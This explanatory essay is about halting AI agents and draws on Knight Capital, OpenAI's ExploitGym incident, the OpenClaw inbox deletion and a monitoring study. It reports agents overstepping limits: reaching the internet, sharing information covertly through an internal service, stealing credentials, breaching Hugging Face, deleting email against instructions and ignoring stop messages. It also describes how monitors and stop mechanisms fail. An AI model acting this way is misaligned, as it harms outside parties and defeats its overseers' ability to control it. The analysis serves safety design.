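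Knight used a program called a router to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. In the days before the failure, its staff installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers. A technician missed the eighth, which still held an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the setting that had once switched that function on. The function originally stopped sending orders once it had filled the customer's order, but in 2005 Knight moved the code that counted how much had been filled and never retested the function.

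When the market opened, the eighth server began sending orders continuously. In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, for over 397 million shares. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it had not meant to sell. It lost more than $460 million. That averages nearly 1,500 trades a second and a loss of about $10 million a minute.

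From about 8:01, an hour and a half before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and staff generally didn't read such messages. Senior staff did see large positions building up at the opening, so they spent most of the 45 minutes finding the cause and deciding what to do. Their main monitoring tool fell behind and gave inaccurate reports when trading was heavy, so damage that builds up fast can also delay the response. The tool also didn't display the limits it was supposed to help people enforce.

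Knight had no procedure for such an emergency and no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Its technology team looked for the fault while the router kept trading. While trying to fix it, the team removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. This switched on the old function there too, raising the number of faulty servers from one to as many as eight. Disconnecting the router first would have stopped the orders without anyone needing to find the fault.

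Current AI agents are much slower than Knight's router. Twenty agents each making one call every five seconds would need more than eleven days to make 4 million calls. But an agent can write and start a program that runs at full computer speed, regardless of the agent's own pace.

### Automatic limits and their false halts

An automatic limit halts a system or blocks an action when a measured quantity passes a threshold. People choose the threshold in advance, when they have time to think, and software applies it within a fraction of a second at any hour. This removes most of the delay from noticing a problem, deciding what to do and sending the command, which took up nine and a half of the employee's ten minutes.

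The account in which Knight's unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but the limit wasn't connected to anything that could halt trading. At that morning's average rate, the positions would have passed the limit in about a second. The SEC also faulted Knight for not comparing the orders leaving the router with those going in, which would have shown millions of orders coming out for 212 received. Knight knew how to build such controls, since one of its trading groups had strategies that shut down automatically when they exceeded profit and loss limits. An SEC rule already required brokers to have systematic controls against orders that exceeded their capital thresholds, and SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million in the first enforcement case under that rule.

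For an AI agent, the simplest automatic limit is a cap on the total number of actions. The 300-merge budget in the better task specification counts as an automatic limit if the agent program or the database enforces it. The cap has to cover all the agents together, because 20 agents with 300 merges each could make 6,000. Knight had a similar gap, because some of its trading groups had position limits but no automatic limit covered the whole firm.

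A rate limit reduces the first term in the formula instead. If the mail server accepts one message a minute from the agent, the agent can send ten emails during a ten-minute latency instead of as many as 120. The limit also slows legitimate work, so sending 2,000 legitimate emails would take 33 hours.

Stock exchanges apply the same idea to whole markets. A circuit breaker is a rule that pauses trading when prices move too far too fast, which gives people time to find out what is happening. In March 2020 the S&P 500 index of large American companies fell by 7% on four days, and each time a circuit breaker paused trading in US stocks for 15 minutes. Human officials would find it hard to do this as effectively, because they would have to agree on a halt while prices were falling and traders were lobbying them. But a circuit breaker responds only to what it measures. One based on a market index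 would have been little use against Knight's error, because the firm was buying some stocks and selling others.

The main drawback of automatic limits is the false halt, in which a limit stops work that was going well. As with broken instructions, small chances add up over a long job. Suppose a limit checks the database job once a minute, and each check has a 0.1% chance of halting the job wrongly. Over eight hours, or 480 checks, the chance of at least one false halt is about 38%. The employee would find the job unfinished on more than one morning in three and soon be tempted to raise the threshold or switch the limit off.

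Whether false halts are worth tolerating depends on the stakes. If a false halt costs the company $200 in delayed work and a real fault left running costs $20,000, halting is worthwhile whenever the chance of a real fault is above about 1%, so a sensible limit could be wrong almost every time it halts the agent. The company can also reduce the cost of false halts. For example, the limit could hold back only the emails while the agent continues to work on a copy of the database, so that a false alarm would only delay the emails by a few hours.

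Stopping a system can itself do damage. Perez points out that stopping an escalator without cause can injure the people riding it. China's stock exchanges introduced a market-wide circuit breaker in January 2016, and it ended trading early on two of the first four trading days. Regulators then suspended it, saying that investors had rushed to sell as prices approached the threshold. Halting an agent can also leave a database half merged, so the company has to decide where in a task the agent can safely stop, as well as when to stop it.

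## Noticing trouble and deciding to stop the agent

In the ten-minute example, noticing the wrong merges and deciding to halt the job took nine minutes. That assumed the alarm went off promptly and the employee got out of bed and believed it. The best data on how closely people watch their agents come from programmers using Claude Code.

### How closely people watch their agents

In February 2026 Anthropic published an analysis of millions of interactions with its models. Some came from Claude Code, where the researchers could follow a session from start to finish. The rest came from thousands of companies that build their own agents on Anthropic's models, and for these the researchers could see only individual tool calls. A Claude model classified the interactions, because privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the conversations.

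As Claude Code users gain experience, they more often let the agent work without approving each action, but they also interrupt it more often. Users with fewer than 50 sessions use full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share is over 40%. New users interrupt about 5% of turns and experienced users about 9%, where a turn is one stretch of work by the agent before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

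Anthropic's main explanation is that experienced users have switched to letting the agent work, watching what it does, and stepping in when something goes wrong. Another explanation, given in a footnote, is that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more correction. Some of the rise may also come from what counts as an interruption. A new user who approves every action can refuse a bad one at the approval prompt, while a user on automatic approval has to interrupt the agent to stop it.

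The reasons people interrupt give some help in choosing between these explanations. Anthropic sorted 500,000 interruptions, and the most common reasons were:

| Reason for interrupting | Share |
|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| The user had enough help to carry on alone | 7% |
| The user wanted to do the next step personally | 7% |
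| The user changed the requirements | 5% |

Most of these interruptions are ordinary steering. Some of the corrections presumably prevented damage, but preventing damage is too uncommon to be listed as a separate reason. If the same shares hold for experienced users, they interrupt about 3% of their turns to correct the agent or give it context. They are clearly watching the agent to some extent, but the study doesn't report how many turns deserved an interruption and didn't get one, so we can't judge whether they watch closely enough.

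Between August and December 2025, interventions by Anthropic's staff fell from an average of 5.4 per session to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled. If people intervene mostly to fix errors, staff may have intervened less because the agent made fewer of them. They may also have become less watchful, and the averages can't show which explanation is right.

The figures describe short stretches of work by someone at a keyboard. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, which is easy to sit through. The longest turns, about one in a thousand, nearly doubled in length between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45. An interruption rate averaged over all turns is therefore almost no evidence of how people supervise the long runs, where attention is most likely to lapse. Anthropic also points out that software is easier to check than most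 work, because a programmer can run it and see whether it works.

Among companies that build their own agents, supervision seems to decrease as the work gets harder. Anthropic found some human involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because the classifier sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none.

Agents notice some problems themselves. On complex tasks, Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more often than people interrupt it, and more than twice as often as it does on the simplest tasks. But an agent can only ask about what it recognises as doubtful, so one that mistakes a father and son for a single customer won't ask whether they are two people.

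Now that automatic checking is the default in Claude Code, new users no longer start by approving every action, so their habits may differ from those of the users in the study. A later Anthropic report, based on about 400,000 sessions up to April 2026, builds on the autonomy study but is mainly about whether people without coding experience can direct an agent well.

### The 54 days before OpenAI stopped its agents

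The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, happened while OpenAI was running a cybersecurity evaluation called ExploitGym. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure everything its models could do, but had not meant the agents to reach the internet. The dates below come from OpenAI's August technical report, and times are in UTC.

| Date | What happened | What people did |
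|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents gained unintended internet access | An internal team saw instances of it at around this time, and the work continued |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run |
| 5 July | Responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal service | OpenAI opened a security incident, rebuilt the service and resumed evaluations on 7 July |
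| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again | Nobody at OpenAI intervened |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face stopped the intrusion, and disclosed it on 16 July |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool raised another alert at 12:03 | OpenAI began stopping the runs at 17:37 |

OpenAI began stopping the runs 54 days after the first unintended internet access, 22 days after the alert in June, and more than eight days after the first breach of Hugging Face. By then the intrusion had been over for almost a week. Perez notes that Hugging Face detected and halted it without knowing where it came from. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were involved.

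Better detection alone would not have solved this. People or software at OpenAI noticed something wrong in May, in June and early in July. On 27 June, responders knew that supposedly isolated agents were using an internal service as a message board to exchange information. But according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the July incident did not know about the message board or what the agents' communication meant. They repaired the compromised service, but the agents' behaviour was the larger problem, and within about a day of the restart the agents were back on the internet.

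For the same reason, stopping the evaluation in June might only have postponed the break-in. OpenAI did interrupt the evaluations for about two days in July, but it gained little because it restarted them before anyone understood what the agents were doing.

Even on 19 July, the first run was halted more than five and a half hours after the alert. An agent making one call every five seconds would make about 4,000 calls in that time. At 14:43, nearly three hours before the halt, agents were using stolen credentials to read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert.

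OpenAI concedes that it could have responded earlier to some of the early signals. It is now defining which kinds of behaviour require escalation and who may pause or end the activity, which suggests that staff had no clear rules on either in June. A security team investigating odd network traffic also had an innocent explanation ready, because the hacking test under way was supposed to produce such traffic. That makes the June decision easier to understand, and it's a reason to set the threshold for stopping before a test begins.

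The test conditions were unusual, and OpenAI's commercial products run with more safeguards. But Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta both said in the following weeks that their models had also hacked real systems during testing before release.

### How often anyone stops a harmful AI system

Perez's study of recorded AI harms is the broadest attempt to count how often stops come late. He took 1,400 incidents between 2003 and 2026 from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near-harms, and dropped 187 in which AI was incidental to the harm. In 972 of the remaining 1,213 (80%), nothing interrupted the system while it was causing harm. He did not count a company as having stopped the system if it withdrew the product after the harm was complete.

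The other 241 incidents ended in a stop of some kind:

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| The company that ran or developed it | 76 |
| A government agency | 58 |
| A court | 41 |
| A platform or cloud provider | 34 |
| A cutoff built into the system | 32 |

Only the last row describes a kill switch in the strict sense, one that is triggered inside the system in real time. That row accounts for 13% of the stops and under 3% of all the incidents.

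Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, classified the incidents separately, using rules that Perez had fixed in advance. They agreed on what had stopped the system, if anything, in 80% of cases, but agreed on the harder question of whether a stop would have been possible in only 60%. Perez settled the disagreements by a set procedure, and decided the disputed cases about agents and physical harm himself. He also rechecked 24 difficult cases in which the models agreed, and changed five of them. Errors on this scale would not change the broad pattern, but the finer divisions are less certain.

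The more serious limitation is that early stops may never be recorded. Suppose operators stop 900 out of 1,000 dangerous agents before they do any harm, and nobody reports those stops. The database would contain only the other 100 agents, and the share stopped would be zero, although stops had worked 90% of the time. The database does accept near-harms, which partly helps, but the news rarely covers a stop that prevented harm. Many entries also concern deepfakes and false information, for which there may be no running agent to stop. So neither the 80% figure nor the 32 built-in stops gives a failure or success rate for kill switches, because nobody knows how many of the systems had one.

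Perez counted 120 incidents as agentic, meaning the system pursued an objective over several steps with limited supervision. Someone or something stopped 32% of these, compared with 18% of incidents involving non-agentic tools. Most of the agentic incidents have little in common with those an office agent might cause, because the category includes self-driving cars and patrol robots, and 81 of the 120 involved physical harm.

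In 82 of his agentic incidents, nobody stopped the agent. In 35 of these, something needed for a stop was missing, and in 30 of those 35 the missing part was technical. In the other 47, or 57%, a stop was available but nobody used it. The equivalent share for non-agentic tools is 26%. The 57% is rough, because the two language models disagreed most about whether a stop was missing or unused. But it suggests that giving people a switch solves less than half of the problem.

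### Why people leave the button alone

In the escalator accident near Boston, about 12 people walked past the trapped man before someone called the emergency number, roughly 18 minutes after he fell, according to Elevator World's *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe*. Perez adds that two people pulled at him briefly and moved on. They saw that he was in trouble and wanted to help, but did not connect the trouble with the stop button beside them.

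This was an extreme case. Perez cites a study of security-camera footage in which at least one bystander intervened in nine out of ten public conflicts. When another person's clothing caught in an escalator at the same station, the rider just ahead pressed the emergency stop, according to WHDH's *New video shows escalator injury at Davis Square T station* (2026). That rider was beside the accident as it happened. Someone who arrives later has to work out what is going on and whether anyone else is dealing with it. The on-call staff at OpenAI were in that position, as is an employee who opens a log at one in the morning.

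Pilots are a better comparison for professional operators, because they are trained, are watching, and have both the authority to abandon a landing and a written rule for when to do it. An approach is unstable if, for example, the aircraft is too fast or too high when it should be settled for landing. Airline policy then generally requires a go-around, in which the crew abandons the landing, climbs away and tries again. About 4% of approaches are unstable, according to Flight Safety Foundation's *Foundation Releases Go-Around Execution and Decision-Making Project Final Report* (2017), and crews go around in only about 3% of those. At that rate, crews would continue 388 of every 400 unstable approaches.

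*Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (Blajev and Curtis, 2017) draws on surveys of pilots and their managers. Pilots did not think the criteria for a go-around were realistic, and they underestimated the risk of continuing the approach. Managers rarely followed up when a crew broke the rule, and the industry had come to accept this as normal. Most unstable approaches end in a safe landing, so pilots who ignore the rule usually learn that they can do so without harm.

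Some of these decisions were probably right. Crews report that about one go-around in ten has a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding the aircraft's limits, partly because the manoeuvre is rare and they get little practice. Blajev and Curtis accept that the existing criteria may encourage go-arounds when landing would carry very little risk, and proposed revised ones. But they also cite an analysis of 16 years of accidents in which aircraft left the runway, which found that going around could have prevented 83% of them. So the 3% rate is too low, even if the right rate is well below 100%.

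Someone supervising an AI agent faces the same pressures with less training to counter them. Vigilance fades first. If an agent goes wrong on one night in 200, an employee who reads its log every morning will on average read more than six months of clean logs before the first bad one, and by then she'll be skimming. The professional testers described earlier lost most of their vigilance within about fifty prompts.

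Anthropic attributes the rise in automatic approval to trust that builds gradually. An agent that has worked well for 199 nights has earned that trust, but its record is poor evidence of what it will do on the rare night when it meets a case nobody thought of.

The employee also bears the consequences of a false alarm alone. If she lets the job run and it goes wrong, she shares the blame with the agent and whoever approved the project. Even if she stops a real fault early, there may be little harm to point to afterwards. The easiest choice for her is to wait for more evidence, while the agent makes another 12 tool calls a minute.

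Blajev and Curtis recommend that airlines investigate every approach that continues to an unstable landing, without punishing anyone, and set targets for how often crews comply. A company running agents could likewise review alarms that nobody acted on as well as accidents, and make clear that a mistaken halt won't count against the person who ordered it.

### What automatic warnings add

Blajev and Curtis thought that automatic cockpit alerts might be the most effective remedy, because an alert leaves less to judgement. Software can also check every action without the lapses that boredom causes in people. But someone still has to act on the warning. The Flight Safety Foundation also describes a cargo plane's crew who continued an unstable approach through several automatic warnings about their rate of descent, and OpenAI's monitoring tool gave its alert 22 days before anyone stopped the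 runs.

*SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) describes a monitor that tries to predict, ideally before any harm occurs, violations that no single step would reveal. For example, an agent may read a confidential file, summarize it, and email the summary to an outsider, and each step looks acceptable on its own. The monitor tracks the most sensitive data the agent has seen, the most powerful tool it has used, and whether its actions can be reversed. It combines these into one of five risk levels, from safe to violated.

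The researchers turned each risk level into a forecast using a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of moving to each level next depends only on the current level. They estimated those chances separately for four kinds of task, using 285 recorded runs. In communication tasks, for instance, an agent at the second-lowest level had an 85% chance of reaching a violation within five steps. When the forecast passes a threshold, the monitor can block the action or pause the agent. Looking up the forecast takes less than a thousandth of a millisecond.

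On 72 further runs, the monitor caught 94.7% of the violations and raised a false alarm in 11.8% of the safe runs. A language model that judged each step separately caught 52.6%, with false alarms in 38.2%. The monitor's warnings came 3.7 steps before the violation on average, and mostly between two and seven steps before. How much time that allows depends on the agent's pace, for which the table uses the step times from the previous section:

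| Time per step | 2 steps | 3.7 steps | 7 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds (fast mode) | 4 s | 7 s | 14 s |
| 5 seconds (typical) | 10 s | 19 s | 35 s |
| 23 seconds (average, including slow tools) | 46 s | 85 s | 161 s |

A warning that comes 19 seconds ahead is useful mainly if the agent program pauses the agent by itself and asks a person afterwards. That is ample time for software, but not enough to wake anyone. Someone already looking at the screen might manage to press a key, but would hardly have time to read the log first. An employee who needs ten minutes to respond would need the warning 120 steps ahead at the typical pace.

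The accuracy figures are weak evidence that the monitor can distinguish a run that is going wrong from a safe run of the same kind. Across all 357 runs in the study, every communication task ended in a violation, as did 80% of the data-handling tasks but only 3% to 4% of the programming and system-administration tasks. This is good evidence that some kinds of task are much riskier than others. It also means that a rule could work well without watching the agent. If it raised an alarm before the first step of every communication or data-handling run, it would catch 180 of the 186 violations (97%) and raise a false alarm in 20 of the 171 safe runs (12%). Those rates are almost the same as the monitor's.

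Part of the difficulty is that the monitor tracks which tools the agent uses but not what it writes. It counts an email sent after the agent has read sensitive data as a violation, even if the agent removed everything confidential from the message. In the database job, it would flag the first correct email just as it would the first wrong one. An alarm that compares phone numbers within each merged pair is far simpler and would suit that job better, because it checks for the mistake itself.

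Dhodapkar and Pishori also conclude that every agent will eventually commit a violation if it runs unsupervised for long enough. This follows from their model, in which an agent that has seen sensitive data and used a powerful tool can never return to a lower level on either count. The researchers acknowledge that real agents finish their tasks and stop. Their tests used simulated tasks that averaged about eight steps, so they provide little evidence about an agent that works all night.

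False alarms become a bigger problem outside the laboratory because real violations are rarer there than in the test runs, about half of which contained one. Suppose the monitor kept the same accuracy on 10,000 real jobs, of which 100 were going wrong. It would raise 95 correct alarms and about 1,170 false ones, so only one alarm in 13 would be real. If a false halt costs $200 and an uncaught fault costs $20,000, as estimated earlier, pausing the job at every alarm would still be the right choice. But a person who has to get up for 12 false alarms before the first real one will probably silence the phone before it comes.

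It makes sense for software to pause the agent and for a person to decide whether to resume it. Then if the employee sleeps through the alarm, she loses some work, but the agent doesn't send more wrong emails.

OpenAI has moved part of the way towards this since the incident. It is extending software that reads its models' reasoning and actions, and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces. The most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If the people paged can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This reverses the default from June, when the on-call staff needed a reason to stop the evaluation. The company is also working on a way to end an evaluation automatically when nobody answers the page.

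OpenAI estimates that this monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It made that estimate after studying the incident in detail, so the next unfamiliar kind of misbehaviour may be harder to spot. Two 30-minute periods also add up to an hour, during which one agent at the typical pace makes 720 tool calls and 700 agents make about half a million. An hour is a great improvement on 22 days when an intrusion takes several days to develop, but it is too slow to save a database that disappears in nine seconds.

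## What a stop reaches and what keeps running

When the employee presses stop at ten past one, what ends depends on where the command takes effect. The job involves a model, an agent program, a mail server and perhaps several outside services, and stopping one of them can leave the others running. Perez points out that the model's developer, the company using the agent and the infrastructure operator can each stop part of such a system, but none can stop all of it.

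### Where a stop can act

| Where the stop acts | What ceases | What can continue | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's output | New requests, if the model complies | Commands already running, and the whole job if the model doesn't comply | The user can ask, but the result depends on the model |
| The agent program | Calls to the model and new tool calls | Background programs, sub-agents that run separately, scheduled jobs | Whoever runs the program |
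| A tool | One kind of action, such as sending email | Every other kind, and requests the tool has already accepted | The company or the tool's supplier |
| Access credentials | New logins with the revoked password or key | Sessions already open, other keys, work that needs no login | The account's administrator |
| The server | Everything on that machine | Copies on other machines, jobs at outside services, and the agent itself if something restarts it | The company or its cloud provider |
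| The network | Traffic to and from the blocked addresses | Work inside the machine, and jobs already handed to outside services | The network's administrator, or the site at the other end |

If the employee's command reaches only the agent program, the program stops calling the model, so the agent can't begin another merge, but the mail server still sends the messages it holds. If the agent wrote a script to send the remaining emails and started it in the background, the script keeps sending them because it runs without the agent. If the agent has also given an outside mailing service a list of customers to write to at six in the morning, the service will do so unless someone cancels the order.

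OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and control through messaging apps, has separate commands for several of these cases. The chat command /stop aborts the current run, clears the session's queued follow-up messages and stops any sub-agents the run started, according to *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, a record of a change to OpenClaw's code. Programs running in the background need a separate command, and OpenClaw's *FAQ* tells users to ask the agent to run it, so stopping them this way depends on the model's cooperation. After /stop, the agent program is still running and can start new work. A different command shuts it down, according to the how-to site allthings.how, which recommends checking afterwards whether the program still responds, because a second copy may be running on the same machine.

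Revoking credentials can also cut off background scripts, which need the company's credentials as much as the agent does. But many services check credentials only when a session opens, so a script that has already logged in may keep its access for hours. The company also can't revoke credentials it doesn't know the agent has. OpenAI's agents used stolen credentials in July, and revoking the ones OpenAI had issued would not have cancelled the stolen ones.

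A stop at the server can apply to either of two machines, because the agent program usually runs on one and the model on another, which belongs to the model's developer. The developer can cut off every agent that relies on the model, but this is a very broad measure. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. Perez recounts that Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone, and full access did not return until 1 July. Even a stop this broad would not end a script that an agent had already started on a customer's machine.

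An organisation whose systems an agent is using can block it without knowing whose it is. Hugging Face shut OpenAI's agents out of its systems in July, but this did not halt the test runs at OpenAI. Feldgoise and colleagues expect that stopping an agent that has escaped its test environment without its operator's knowledge may require several broad shutdowns at once. The people who control those shutdowns may have nothing to do with the agent, so someone has to find them and persuade them to act.

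### The agent that deleted a researcher's email

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected an OpenClaw agent to her personal inbox, and it began deleting her email. The agent had lost an instruction. Messages telling it to stop failed, but halting it at the computer worked. Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's posts about the incident and a screenshot of her messages to the agent. The incident led Wang and colleagues to test whether agents keep instructions after a summary.

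Yue had told the agent to suggest emails to archive or delete, and to take no action until she approved. This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. Her real inbox was so large that the program had to summarise the conversation, and Yue says her instruction was lost in the process. The agent then archived or trashed hundreds of emails without showing her a plan.

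When Yue confronted the agent afterwards, it wrote that it remembered the rule and had broken it. Her question had restated the rule, so the agent could have written the same apology whether or not the rule was in its context when it deleted the emails. So the apology doesn't refute her explanation, though it seems to.

She noticed the problem quickly and at 6:00 pm asked the agent what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept issuing commands, including one with the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old".

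The likely reason is how OpenClaw's code handles chat messages. The program compares each message with a list of stop phrases. If the whole message matches one, the program aborts the run without consulting the model. Otherwise, it treats the message as conversation. The code change mentioned above shows that the list previously contained only the /stop command and six words (stop, esc, abort, wait, exit and interrupt). None of Yue's messages matched. If her version used that list, "STOP" alone would have halted the agent, but the program would have passed "STOP OPENCLAW" to the model as conversation. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* reports that readers told her about the built-in "stop" afterwards.

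The user finally stopped the deletions by running to the computer, a Mac mini, and killing every OpenClaw process on it. This required no cooperation from the model and no particular wording, but it did not restore the deleted emails.

Asking a model to stop and stopping the program can look the same to the user, since both can be done by typing a short message into the same chat window. Only stopping the program works if the model ignores the message, and users may not know which they have done until they see whether the agent halts.

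OpenClaw's developers responded by making the program recognise more phrases as stop commands. The code change added "stop openclaw" and "stop don't do anything", and the release notes in OpenClaw (2026) also list "do not do that", so each of Yue's three messages would now abort the run. This helps, but a frightened user can easily type something that isn't on any list. The list in the current FAQ omits "stop it" and also "wait", which used to work. By default, the program passes any unlisted message to the model at the next break in its work. Users can choose a setting in which any new message aborts the run. OpenClaw's web page also has a Stop button, which doesn't depend on wording and is the better model for the employee's phone.

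### When the user changes the request partway

A user who wants to redirect an agent without ending the job would naturally send the model a message. *When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tests how well this works. Its benchmark, InterruptBench, uses 165 tasks on working copies of websites, including a shop, a discussion forum and a map. The agent begins with a request that is incomplete, mistaken or too detailed. About 60% of the way through, measured against an earlier uninterrupted run, a new message adds a requirement, corrects an error or withdraws a detail. The agent succeeds only if it satisfies the final version of the request.

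The table gives success rates for added requirements, calculated from the researchers' counts. The middle column shows how often an agent met the final request by chance, without receiving the message.

| Model | Without the message | With the message |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 13% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13% | 44% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12% | 30% |
| Qwen3 | 8% | 27% |
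| Mistral Large 3 | 8% | 22% |

The agents clearly used the new information, but even the best of them failed in 45% of cases. Corrections gave a similar result for Claude Opus 4.5, whose success rate passed 50% within about 15 further actions. Without the correction, most models almost never succeeded. Withdrawing a detail made less difference, because agents that were not told of the withdrawal often met the final request anyway. Being told mainly helped agents finish sooner.

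The web tasks are difficult, so some of these failures would probably have happened without an interruption. The models also date from 2025, and newer ones are likely to do better. More importantly, Zou and colleagues never asked an agent to halt. Even when details were withdrawn, the agent still had a task to complete, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often a model obeys a plain order to stop.

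The results give the employee a reason to stop the agent rather than correct it while it works. If she types that relatives may share an address, the agent may apply the correction to the next pair or carry on as before, and she has to wait to find out which. Stopping the program, rewriting the task and starting again takes longer, but no more emails go out in the meantime.

### Half-finished work

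Stopping the program at an arbitrary moment can itself do damage. Suppose each merge takes three tool calls. The agent copies the son's details into the father's record, moves the son's orders there, and then deletes the son's record. If the program stops after the first call, the father's record contains his son's details, but the son's orders are still in a separate record. Staff may find this harder to recognise and repair than a completed merge.

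If each call takes five seconds, a cycle lasts 20 seconds, and the records are inconsistent for ten of those seconds, from the end of the first call to the end of the third. A halt at a random moment therefore has a 50% chance of leaving a pair half merged. If 20 agents were working in parallel, it would leave about ten such pairs. A restart can add more errors. If the program stops after sending an email but before recording it, the agent may send the email again the next day.

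Engineers who work with heavy machinery have long had to plan for this. A running chemical plant keeps heat, pressure and reacting material under control, and cutting the power without preparation can cause the release that the operators were trying to prevent. Perez cites IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, which defines three categories of stop. A category 0 stop removes power immediately. A category 1 stop brings the machine to a controlled halt and then removes power. A category 2 stop brings the machine to a controlled halt and leaves the power on.

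Killing an agent's process is close to a category 0 stop. In the equivalent of category 1, the agent program starts no new merges, completes or reverses the current one, and then shuts down. Pressing Escape in Claude Code is more like category 2, because the program remains ready to continue and keeps its access rights.

A controlled stop is better for the database, where finishing the current merge would take at most ten seconds. It's worse when damage accumulates very fast. At Knight Capital's average rate of loss, ten more seconds would have cost about $1.7 million. It's also the wrong choice when an agent is sending customer data to a stranger, because ending the leak at once matters more than avoiding a few half-merged records.

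Ordinary software should manage the controlled stop and end the process after a fixed time. If the model has to clean up before it halts, the stop again depends on the model following an instruction, and the model may treat finishing the job as part of the cleanup.

Preparation can remove most of this conflict. A database can treat several changes as one transaction, applying either all of them or none. If the three changes in a merge form a transaction, killing the process partway through leaves both records as they were. The company would then lose little by choosing the faster stop.

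Process plants commonly have safety systems that move the plant towards a safe state if power or a signal fails. An agent's permission to send email could work in a similar way, expiring every minute unless a monitoring program renewed it. If the connection to that program broke, the agent would soon be unable to send email. An ordinary stop command would not get through a broken connection, so the agent would keep running.

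### Halting the database agent

For the overnight job, the employee's one button should trigger the whole procedure. ISO 13850, the standard for emergency stops on machinery, likewise requires that a single human action be enough. A sensible order would be:

1. Block outgoing mail from the agent's account and hold the messages already on the mail server. This comes first because nobody can recall an email.
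2. Tell the agent program to start no new tool calls, and do the same for every sub-agent.
3. Allow ten seconds for the current merges to finish or reverse, then kill the agent program and any scripts it started.
4. Revoke the agent's passwords and keys, and close its open sessions at the database and the mail server.
5. Cancel scheduled jobs, turn off automatic restarts, and contact any outside service that has received instructions from the agent.
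6. Check the database log and the mail server for new activity over the next several minutes.
7. Save the logs and a copy of the database as it stands, before anyone repairs it.

Revoking the database password first would be quicker, but it could leave records half merged unless each merge is a transaction. If the agent is leaking data or working around the stop, steps 3 and 4 should happen immediately, with no grace period. Restarting should be a separate decision by a named person who knows what went wrong. When OpenAI resumed its evaluations in July, nobody there knew what had gone wrong.

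The company should try all this before the first real night, on a copy of the database and with a mail server that delivers only to test addresses. The test needs at least one sub-agent, a background script, a scheduled job and a few dozen queued emails, because a simple stop is likely to miss these. Someone then presses the button on the phone in the middle of a merge and records the time of the last database change, the time of the last email and the number of half-merged pairs. Leaving the system alone until the next morning will show whether anything restarts it.

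One successful test is weak evidence that a stop works, because the result depends on what the agent was doing when the stop arrived. If a stop fails to reach something one time in ten, ten independent tests have a 35% chance of missing the fault, and 30 tests have a 4% chance. Because the button triggers everything automatically, it is practical to run 30 tests at different points in the job.

### Who may stop an agent

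Yue's agent ignored its owner, but an agent can also obey the wrong person. Perez describes a case from *Agents of Chaos*, a 2026 study by Shapira and colleagues. A stranger changed his display name to match an agent owner's and told the agent to shut down. The agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator privileges. It had judged the speaker's identity mainly by the display name and the tone of the conversation.

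A test that measured only whether the agent accepted shutdown would have counted this as a success. But anyone who can imitate the owner could halt a company's work at any time, and here the stranger also gained control of the agent. A stop command therefore needs authentication, a check that the person giving it is who they claim to be. The agent program should do this by requiring a login or checking an account number that users can't change, because a model that judges identity from the wording of a message can be fooled.

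The software that carries out the stop needs protection too. In 2017, investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malware that attackers had built to reprogram the plant's safety controllers. They discovered it only because it accidentally shut the plant down.

But strict authentication can keep out people who need to stop the system. Perez imagines an agent that lets an oven overheat when the only person at home is a child without an account. Washington's transit authority once faced a similar choice and did not advertise the stop buttons on its escalators, for fear that pranksters would press them and riders would fall. It put up prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the person.

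The company can resolve much of this by separating a pause from the other actions a stop command might take. Any logged-in employee could pause the database job, since a mistaken pause costs about $200 by the earlier estimate. Only named staff could restart the agent, delete its files or change its access rights. California's oil refinery rules divide authority similarly, letting any employee recommend a shutdown because of a safety hazard and the qualified operator in charge of the unit order one. For an agent that edits records, it seems safer to let any employee pause it without waiting for someone in charge, because pausing it is much less dangerous than shutting down a refinery.

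### What the law requires

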